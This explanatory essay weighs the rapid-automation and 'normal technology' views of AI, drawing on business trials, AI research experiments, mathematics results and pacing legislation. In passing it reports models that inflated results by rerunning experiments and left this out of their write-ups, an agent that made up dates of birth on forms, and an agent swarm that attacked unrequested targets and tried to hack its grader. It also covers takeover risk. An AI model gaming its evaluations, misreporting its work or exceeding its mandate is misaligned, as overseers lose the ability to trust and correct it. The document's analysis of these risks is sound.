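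By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up. Six months later it still made fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

The newest models have also struggled to run businesses. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, email and web hosting, and ran for 77 hours without human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money.

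| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it hardly traded. Claude Fable 5.2 sold services such as energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7% of people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with roughly 4% for human-run businesses. Few human founders would make a profit within 77 hours, so the comparison of sales rates is more informative than the losses. The figures also exclude the cost of running the models.

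Some of the obstacles were legal rather than commercial. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and asked for human help 21 times. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to invent a date of birth for sign-up forms, while Gemini 4 Neon got past this obstacle by making one up, which it did twice. The models were able to fill in the forms but lacked a legal identity. Websites could remove this limit by accepting registered agents, but an agent can't properly remove it alone.

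Andon Labs also runs a simulated test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which each model manages a vending business for a simulated year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The simulation can measure whether an agent stays organised over a long period, but it can't reproduce obstacles such as a reporter who spends an afternoon persuading the agent to give away its stock, or a form that asks for a date of birth.

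### New firms instead of old ones

If reorganising an existing firm is the slow part, new firms built around AI could avoid it. The Andon Labs businesses, where people make as few of the decisions as possible, are extreme examples and show that this approach doesn't work yet. A more likely route in the near future is a start-up with a small human team and many agents.

People often judge such start-ups by revenue per employee, which can mislead. Suppose a company with ten employees has sales of $20 million, or $2 million each. If it pays $12 million to an AI company for its models and $5 million to outside contractors, only $3 million remains, or $300,000 per employee. People outside the company still do much of the work. The ratio also doesn't show where the sales came from. A start-up that sells a new service to banks may grow very fast without taking customers from any of them.

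Tomoro, one of the firms that OpenAI bought to build its deployment business, illustrates this. It built AI systems for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell, and grew by helping established companies adopt AI rather than trying to replace them. The consulting firms McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini have invested in the Deployment Company, even though Axios observes that AI companies are taking on work traditionally left to consultants.

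Start-ups also need other people's approval. A new firm that sells software to a bank has to pass the bank's checks on suppliers, so part of the slow process moves to the customer. In a licensed industry, the new firm may need longer than its established rival. If it had to wait 18 months for a banking licence, it would need 19.4 months to start processing loans, even if the first part went ten times faster. The existing bank, which already has a licence, would need 11.4 months. The shortcut works best where customers buy for themselves and no licence is needed, as with consumer software.

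Buying an old firm may be a quicker way to change it. Private equity companies, which buy businesses to improve and resell them, hold large stakes in OpenAI's Deployment Company. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses worldwide. An owner who can replace the managers doesn't need to persuade them, and so can order some of the changes that require consent in the bank's project. Employees would still need time to learn their new jobs, and regulators would still have to approve the system, but the owner could repeat a redesign that worked in one company across dozens of others.

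## Can AI become broadly capable in the lab, or must it learn from real use?

AI could take over the work of adopting AI only after learning to do that work, and the two camps disagree about where it would learn. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect AI companies to develop broadly capable AI in their own laboratories, so a system that could do almost any job would exist before banks, courts and hospitals had changed much. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI becomes good at most real jobs only by doing them, badly at first, in organisations that let it try. If they are right, slow adoption delays the development of capable AI as well as its benefits.

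Suppose an AI needs five rounds of improvement before it can run a company's purchasing department. Each round takes six months in the laboratory and 18 months of use in real companies, where people find out what goes wrong, so the whole process takes ten years. If AI researchers cut the laboratory work to one week per round, the process still takes more than seven and a half years. If that laboratory work can also teach the AI everything it needs, the process takes five weeks.

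### The ladder of generality

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality. Each rung reduces the effort of making a computer do a new task and widens the range of tasks people can give it. A programmer who wanted to filter spam once had to write the rules by hand. With machine learning, the programmer only had to collect examples of spam. With a language model, a user can describe the task in a sentence.

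Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in some fields AI can do the work without further development. Language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation app. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. According to *Lab vs. Life*, it needed three hours of training to play better than any person in history.

Chess suits this kind of learning because a computer can simulate the game perfectly from its rules, every game ends in a clear result, and losing hurts nobody. Persuading the nurses on a hospital ward to change how they hand over patients at the end of a shift is harder to learn this way. A simulated ward would have to predict how those particular nurses would react, which is what the AI needs to learn. It might take months to tell whether the new routine worked, and failed attempts would harm patients.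 Driving is easier to simulate than a hospital ward, but developers still needed two decades of road tests.

### The loop between use and improvement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, developers release a product, users discover where it fails, and developers use those findings to build a version that can handle harder conditions. This loop took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies, and where knowledge is tacit, it may have to run separately in each organisation.

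Narayanan and Kapoor expect the limits to be tightest where AI has to discover something nobody knows yet. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy usually requires experiments on people, which have social costs. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up these experiments quickly.

None of this requires slow progress in the laboratory. Their essay allows that recursive self-improvement might speed up the development of AI methods without limit, although they think automation is more likely to grow gradually. They doubt that better methods alone would produce an AI that is useful across the economy.

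This is why the joint statement for Asterisk describes strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. The same AI agent may handle refunds well at a shop with a written policy and complete records, and be hopeless at a shop whose policy only the manager knows. A laboratory test can measure the model, but it can't establish that the model would be competent everywhere.

The environment also changes. When machines make a kind of work cheap, people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, some of them new. So if AGI is defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work, the tasks it must cover change from decade to decade.

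The argument works well against definitions that list today's tasks. It is weaker against the strong AGI that both camps defined, because that system would learn and adapt at least as well as top humans. A firm expects a newly qualified accountant to learn its ways within months, even though she has never worked there. An AI that learned as quickly would still need some experience of real work, but no more than a new employee does, and every copy could share it. So a laboratory wouldn't need to teach an AI every job if it could build one that learned well on the job.

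Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one breakthrough would let AI learn efficiently across all tasks, since there may be no single method that works everywhere. Language models can already learn from a few examples in their prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. Some evidence supports their view. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Epoch AI had three leading models play a complex board game repeatedly and keep notes on what they had learned. After 30 attempts, the models were no better at the game.

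### How a laboratory might manage without outside users

Supporters of the rapid automation view can answer that AI companies are themselves workplaces, where researchers can give an AI agent real problems, judge the results and train the next version. If AI became good enough at research, it could look for better ways to learn everything else. *Lab vs. Life* adds that a system with superhuman coding ability might have picked up broader skills, such as managing a long project, that would let it advance in other fields with little feedback. This is a guess about how skills transfer, and leading models' results on office work set by Epoch AI suggest that this transfer hasn't been reliable so far.

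An AI could also generate its own experience, as AlphaZero did. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes a model from Induction Labs that trained on experience it gathered through its own exploration. It then beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal that it hadn't trained on. The result shows that AlphaZero's approach can work outside games. But a terminal resembles chess in that a command either works or it doesn't, and the computer responds at once.

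AI companies also have a source of feedback that developers of earlier technologies lacked. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by early 2026. When people correct its answers, rephrase their questions or give up, they provide clues about what went wrong. The feedback loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe can therefore run on a very large scale before most firms have reorganised anything.

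However, these data have large gaps. A manager who asks a chatbot to draft a redundancy letter rarely returns to describe how the employee took it. Firms also keep their records of sensitive work private. Coding agents produce much better data because they can run a program and check whether it fails.

### Two tests of AI as a researcher

AI research is the job that AI companies most want to automate, and they control almost everything about how people do it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether a model could make a discovery that researchers had recently made. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models tested had never seen the paper describing it.

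Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, equal to running one specialised chip for 125 days. It blocked their internet access and asked each to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. On a more generous reading it achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

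Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a good score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left out its own. A researcher would have had to check everything, which would have used up some of the time automation is supposed to save.

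Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of the original result, as did Claude Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper to read. The difficulty therefore lay in carrying out the idea as well as in having it.

The test was demanding, because most ideas that researchers try fail and a published method is one of the few that worked. It also covered only one technique. It would help to know how often a good researcher with the same computing budget would find something comparable. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

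Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on more open-ended research. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers, both submitted to the leading AI conference NeurIPS, to write out each paper's main question. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike the data it learned from. The agents could not look up the answers because nobody had published them.

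Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for computing. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the experimental choices "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled those the human researchers had started with.

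The agents struggled when their experiments gave disappointing results. They rejected promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents' own AI reviewer criticised their drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

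When the group repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same failures appeared. This time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for larger experiments or writing the paper.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Narayanan and Kapoor were on the core team, which acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team invited collaborators with other views and released the reviews. The failures were clear enough that modest bias would not have changed the verdict. A bigger limitation is that the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic had restricted Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may also have lowered its score in Epoch AI's experiment.

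### How much faster are AI companies working?

These experiments tested whether AI could do research alone. AI can also speed up research by helping human researchers, and the best evidence of this comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress over the previous year and a half.

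| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

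Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The scores also come mainly from tasks with clear answers, so Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on those tasks and much more slowly on others.

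A small randomised experiment gives a similar figure for a different quantity. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two generations of AI, so the gain over working without AI should be larger. But the experiment was a pilot, and a computer could score the task.

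The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws the strongest conclusion from METR's work in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He argues that progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The comparison needs care because the scenario's multiplier covers only better algorithms, which it counts as half of all progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase to a 1.9-fold pace, algorithms would be improving about 2.4 times as fast as without AI. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so 2.4 would be roughly on schedule. The lower estimate of 1.4 would put Anthropic behind the scenario.

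Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the extrapolation. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that people often fail to notice a bottleneck until it holds them back. For example, companies did not see how important energy supply would become until they were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. This is a fair reason not to read much into the absence of visible obstacles. But someone could make the same argument at any speed of progress, so it can't show that a new obstacle will appear.

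By the bottleneck formula, AI would have to take over at least 98% of research to make it 50 times as fast, as the scenario expects by September 2027. If choosing questions and judging results stayed at human speed, they could make up no more than 2% of the effort. But companies might reduce the need for judgement, for example by trying thousands of variations and keeping whichever scores best. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. Epoch AI has begun to map the work by dividing it into more than sixty tasks and rating how far AI automates each one.

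AI companies describe a larger role for AI than the experiments suggest. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol refine a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work. A percentage of decisions can mislead, though, because choosing a problem to study counts the same as choosing an experiment to rerun.

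AI companies also face less institutional friction than other workplaces. They need no licence to use their own models, their staff understand how the models fail, and much of their work already takes place on computers. Their managers want to adopt AI and can pay for it. Their roughly doubled pace is therefore important evidence for both camps. It is far more than the national productivity figures would suggest, so friction probably holds back other organisations. But it is also far from explosive, and slow regulators or reluctant staff can't be the main reason. The remaining explanations are the limits of the models themselves, the supply of computing power, and the time people need to decide what to do and check what the agents have done.

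Most of the evidence comes from one company, and others may differ. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, Google lists its research-automation thresholds as not yet reached for Gemini 4 Argon.

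### What the mathematics results show

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI becoming extremely capable without institutions having to adopt it first. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test. Within months, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, although Epoch AI had revised the test in between. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong the following month, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved within six months.

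These results count against part of the normal technology view. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected relatively few real-world intellectual tasks where AI could far outperform people, as it had in chess. Mathematics now looks like one of those tasks, and it is much richer than chess. The results also make it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know.

Proving a famous conjecture is still different from open-ended research. Bernhard Riemann had stated the question, and mathematicians agreed on what would count as an answer. Nobody had to decide whether the problem was worth solving or whether a messy result was good enough to publish.

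Yet a proof also requires new ideas and the judgement to abandon dead ends, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents seemed to lack. One explanation for the difference is that mathematics provides an outside check on a system's ideas. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) argues that researchers can check a candidate solution in mathematics or programming with almost no effort, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the good ones. The agent studying tables of data had no such check to show that its experiments were too small. Another explanation is that the models behind the autumn's proofs are stronger than Claude Opus 4.8.

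Rerunning the open-ended tests on the newest models would help to separate these explanations. For now, the evidence favours the explanation that checking matters, since even the newest models fell short of the employee standard on Hong's office tasks. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. The gap can widen while AI improves at both, because it is improving much faster where answers are easy to check. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, doubling about every four and a half months.

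Better AI judges might narrow the gap for work such as research papers and strategy memos, where experts can evaluate the result immediately. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. An AI company could use such reviews to train its agents, but only if the reviewers could also recognise good work. The experiment didn't test this, because both papers were poor.

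A better judge can't speed up answers that depend on events in the world. Zitnik points out that biomedical tests are slow and costly, and that each gives only part of the answer. A company that reorganises its sales team must also wait to see the effect, and a bank must wait to learn whether its new borrowers will repay. An AI trained in a laboratory could have excellent general skills and need fewer experiments because it proposed better ones, but it would still have to wait for their results.

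Even if lab work alone can't make AI broadly capable, it can make existing abilities much cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to become more efficient rapidly, because speed and cost are easy to measure. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is already falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. Firms that have held back because of cost could have more reason to adopt AI, even if it never learns to do open-ended work as well as their staff.

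## How much time would slow adoption give society to correct harms?

If AI spreads slowly, people have time to notice harms and fix them. Much of the optimism in the normal technology view depends on this. In his slides, Narayanan says of society's readiness for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

A society can correct a harm if it notices the harm, decides what to do and acts before the harm becomes widespread or irreversible. Correction time is how long those three steps take together, and spreading time is how long the harm takes to become widespread or irreversible.

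Suppose some firms let an AI agent reject job applicants without anyone reading the applications, and the agent wrongly turns away people who have taken time off for illness. A regulator starts work when 1% of firms use the agent, and needs 18 months to gather complaints, write a rule and enforce it. The table uses the logistic curve to compare adoption that reaches half of all firms in six months with adoption that takes ten years to do so.

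| | Half of firms in 6 months | Half of firms in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using the agent when the rule takes effect | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| Harm done by then, in months of every firm using the agent | 12 | 0.26 |
| Share of firms when the rule takes effect, if the regulator starts only at 5% | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |

The fast practice does more than 40 times as much harm before the rule arrives. To stop it at 10% of firms, the regulator would have to finish 18 months of work in about three months. In the last row, the regulator starts later because a slow-spreading harm affects few people at first and is harder to spot. Even then, the regulator acts while nine firms in ten can still avoid the mistake.

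Fixing the problem also gets harder once most firms have dismissed their recruiters. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Slow adoption eases the dilemma because people can spot early adopters' mistakes before everyone else adopts the technology, but only if they look. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis tool before anyone published an independent test of it.

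The time society needs to correct harms can also grow. *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) argues that each new technology shocks society because people find destructive uses sooner than constructive ones, and that laws, norms and treaties then absorb the shock. For example, nuclear weapons came about a decade before civilian nuclear electricity, but no country has used one in war since 1945. Gabe and Shimi think shocks now arrive faster while institutions have weakened, and conclude that human extinction is the default result if AI development continues as it has. Their model doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because they don't estimate how long the shock or the response would take.

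### Attackers don't have to reorganise

Slow adoption gives society no extra time against misuse, and may help attackers. A criminal looking for weaknesses in a hospital's computers needs only a capable model and some time, while the hospital has to get the same tool approved, repair old systems without interrupting care, and train its staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational change. The damage from misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks. Even if the economic argument is entirely right, it doesn't settle how much damage misuse would do.

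The journalist Derek Thompson pressed them on it in May 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agreed that the economic evidence looked normal. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable. He also agreed that safety chaos is normal in the early years of a technology, before regulation catches up.

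Thompson doubted that AI would follow this pattern. Models acquire abilities that their developers did not foresee, so past technologies may be a poor guide to what they will make possible. He concluded that AI is "abnormal" and suggested that this could justify extraordinary rules to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

In their reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object that Thompson never defines "extraordinary" and offer their own definition. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, if it burdens companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, and if it relies on emergency powers or executive orders instead of the normal lawmaking process. They don't rule out such measures, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the reasons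 they want for it.

Their main objection is that restrictions on access would take great effort to enforce and wouldn't last. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and inspections, and sometimes military confrontation. These efforts worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, because its core techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to restrict those models too, and eventually decide what researchers may publish.

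They point to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Encryption turned out to be mainly defensive, which won't be true of every AI capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread through the internet, developers improved their browsers and operating systems, released fixes faster, and paid people who reported flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. Software that finds flaws far faster than any person can has been freely available for years, and defenders have used it well. To defend against biological attacks, governments could require better screening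 of orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

They admit that the transition to the internet was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and government action might have reduced the damage. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at real risk.

Resilience also takes time to build, because some of the organisations that must build it are ones that Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory predicts will adapt slowly. A hospital that takes ten years to reorganise around AI may also take years to defend itself with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the delay so far on American government, where many people can veto a decision and responsibility is spread across many agencies. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, and they think this explains its appeal.

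The two approaches can work together if the restriction is short. Suppose a new model can find flaws that hospitals need 12 months to repair, and a downloadable model with the same ability appears four months later. Keeping the new model from the public protects hospitals for four months and leaves them exposed for the other eight. If hospitals get early access to the model and use it to finish their repairs in four months, the same restriction protects them until the repairs are done. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to this when they say that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

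### Harm that begins inside the laboratory

Supporters of the rapid automation view have a different reason to doubt that slow adoption would help. If a company develops strong AGI, the decisive harm could happen before any customer has used the system, so any correction would have to come during development. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, so slow adoption by banks and hospitals gives no protection.

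Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Without a slowdown, he thinks there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, China could steal a system halfway through the acceleration, and the company that built it would lose the option of slowing down.

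*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the internet using a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is a guess, but the incident shows that a single developer's use of AI can harm outsiders.

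Kokotajlo and his co-authors want to give society more time by slowing AI development itself. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they recommend a deal between all the major powers, under which companies in several countries would advance slowly and in view of one another. Kokotajlo wants the companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers a model learns in training, so that outsiders can check what they are doing.

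### A wait before AI improves AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, outlines American legislation that would slow companies down at the stage where AI helps to build more AI. Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and training.

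The most novel part is a rule that a company must wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Suppose a company has just finished model B with help from model A. Without the rule, B could start work on model C the same day. Under the rule, researchers could still build C with A's help while they and outside evaluators spent two or three months checking whether B cheats or hides its mistakes, before it helped build C.

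Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of commercial pressure.

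Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the voluntary wait is far too short. If six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Under the proposed law, the six waits would total 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra "year or two" in which Amodei thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But the waits would delay AI by their full length only if research stopped during each one, and it wouldn't, because the older models would still be working.

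The *AI 2027* team wants much more time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that a slowdown in America alone could not last long enough because its lead over China is much shorter. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international deal, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Erdil, who expects slower progress, agreed with Kokotajlo in their debate with Patel that if America may need such a treaty, it should stop antagonising China.

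Other critics ask who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should police itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate", but supports Amodei's view that a federal law should let states set stricter rules and keep companies liable for the harm they cause.

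Narayanan has moved closer to part of the proposal. In a September 2026 post, he predicts that even if AI takes over every task that people can clearly specify, people will still do the hard-to-define work between those tasks. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people points at which to oversee the process. Fully closed self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement, could remove those points, so he considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He and Amodei disagree about how near such self-improvement is, but both would put the legal limit in roughly the same place.

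### When slowness costs lives

Slow institutions delay AI's benefits as well as its harms, including in medicine. Amodei estimates that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process. If AI helps researchers find a treatment that would save 5,000 lives a year, each year of unnecessary testing would lead to 5,000 preventable deaths.

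The tests exist because most candidates fail and many cause harm. They catch these problems before a product spreads, so shortening them carelessly would give up the protection that slow adoption provides. But some of the time may be avoidable. A trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large, so better drugs should need smaller trials. Amodei also suggests using AI models to predict toxicity and choose doses, and comparing some patients with simulated control groups. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept such methods, so that they can adopt them once the methods work.

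A smaller trial is easier to recruit for, but it doesn't make a disease progress faster. If a drug is supposed to prevent a relapse within five years, doctors have to wait five years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts relapse. Kapoor and colleagues, who see AI as normal technology, take a similar position. They say that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object to treating preservation of the status quo as a goal in itself.

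Amodei worries that regulation will be too slow both to control AI and to approve the products it helps create. Criminals could be using new models within days while patients wait years for medicines those models helped to design.

### Policies that both sides accept

Proponents of both views agreed on several policies in a joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025. They want developers to disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe, and independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. These measures would help people notice problems sooner, and governments with their own technical experts could then decide sooner how to respond.

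Both sides of the debate say today's AI should not control critical systems, including nuclear weapons and data centres, on its own. This rule would give people more time to correct harms, because a flawed system with little authority is less likely to do something irreversible. Both sides also think the spread of AI is generally good, because defenders learn to use it and everyone learns where it fails.

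The two camps disagree about how far automated research would go, but their strongest shared warning is that rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Both say governments should watch for such gains. The public should therefore learn quickly about capabilities, safety incidents and the rules that companies try to instil in their models.

They still disagree about how well such measures would work if strong AGI arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls outside the model can help manage AI's effects even if alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, remains unsolved. The *AI 2027* team agrees for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

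Agreement has produced little federal law. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and safe harbours. States have done more. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of legislation up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that modest measures mirroring what companies already did had become law, while the most demanding bills had failed. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support. Amodei says transparency was the right first step while the risks were unclear, but governments now also need the power to block a dangerous model.

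## What evidence would settle the dispute?

How much power governments need over AI developers depends partly on which view is right, but the news seldom helps settle the question. People who hold either view would expect AI to beat experts on most benchmarks, gain users quickly and raise productivity only modestly until strong AGI arrives. Record test scores and unremarkable employment reports are therefore weak evidence for one view over the other.

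### How much can one result prove?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one view over another. It is the probability of the result if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. Multiplying the odds you gave the views beforehand by this ratio gives the odds you should hold afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(result if rapid automation is right) / P(result if normal technology is right)

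The probabilities below are illustrative, and neither camp supplied them. The last column starts from even odds.

| Result | Probability on the rapid view | Probability on the normal view | Ratio | Chance that the rapid view is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on another benchmark | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| AI stalls on that benchmark | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Within three years, agents do most of the work of installing AI in firms | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |
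| Agents do not do most of that work | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 39% |

It would take about 38 results like the one in the top row to provide as much evidence as a single result like the one in the third. Even that assumes the 38 are independent, and benchmark scores aren't, because one better model raises most of them at once. Benchmarks are still worth watching, because we would learn more from a stall than from another record (second row).

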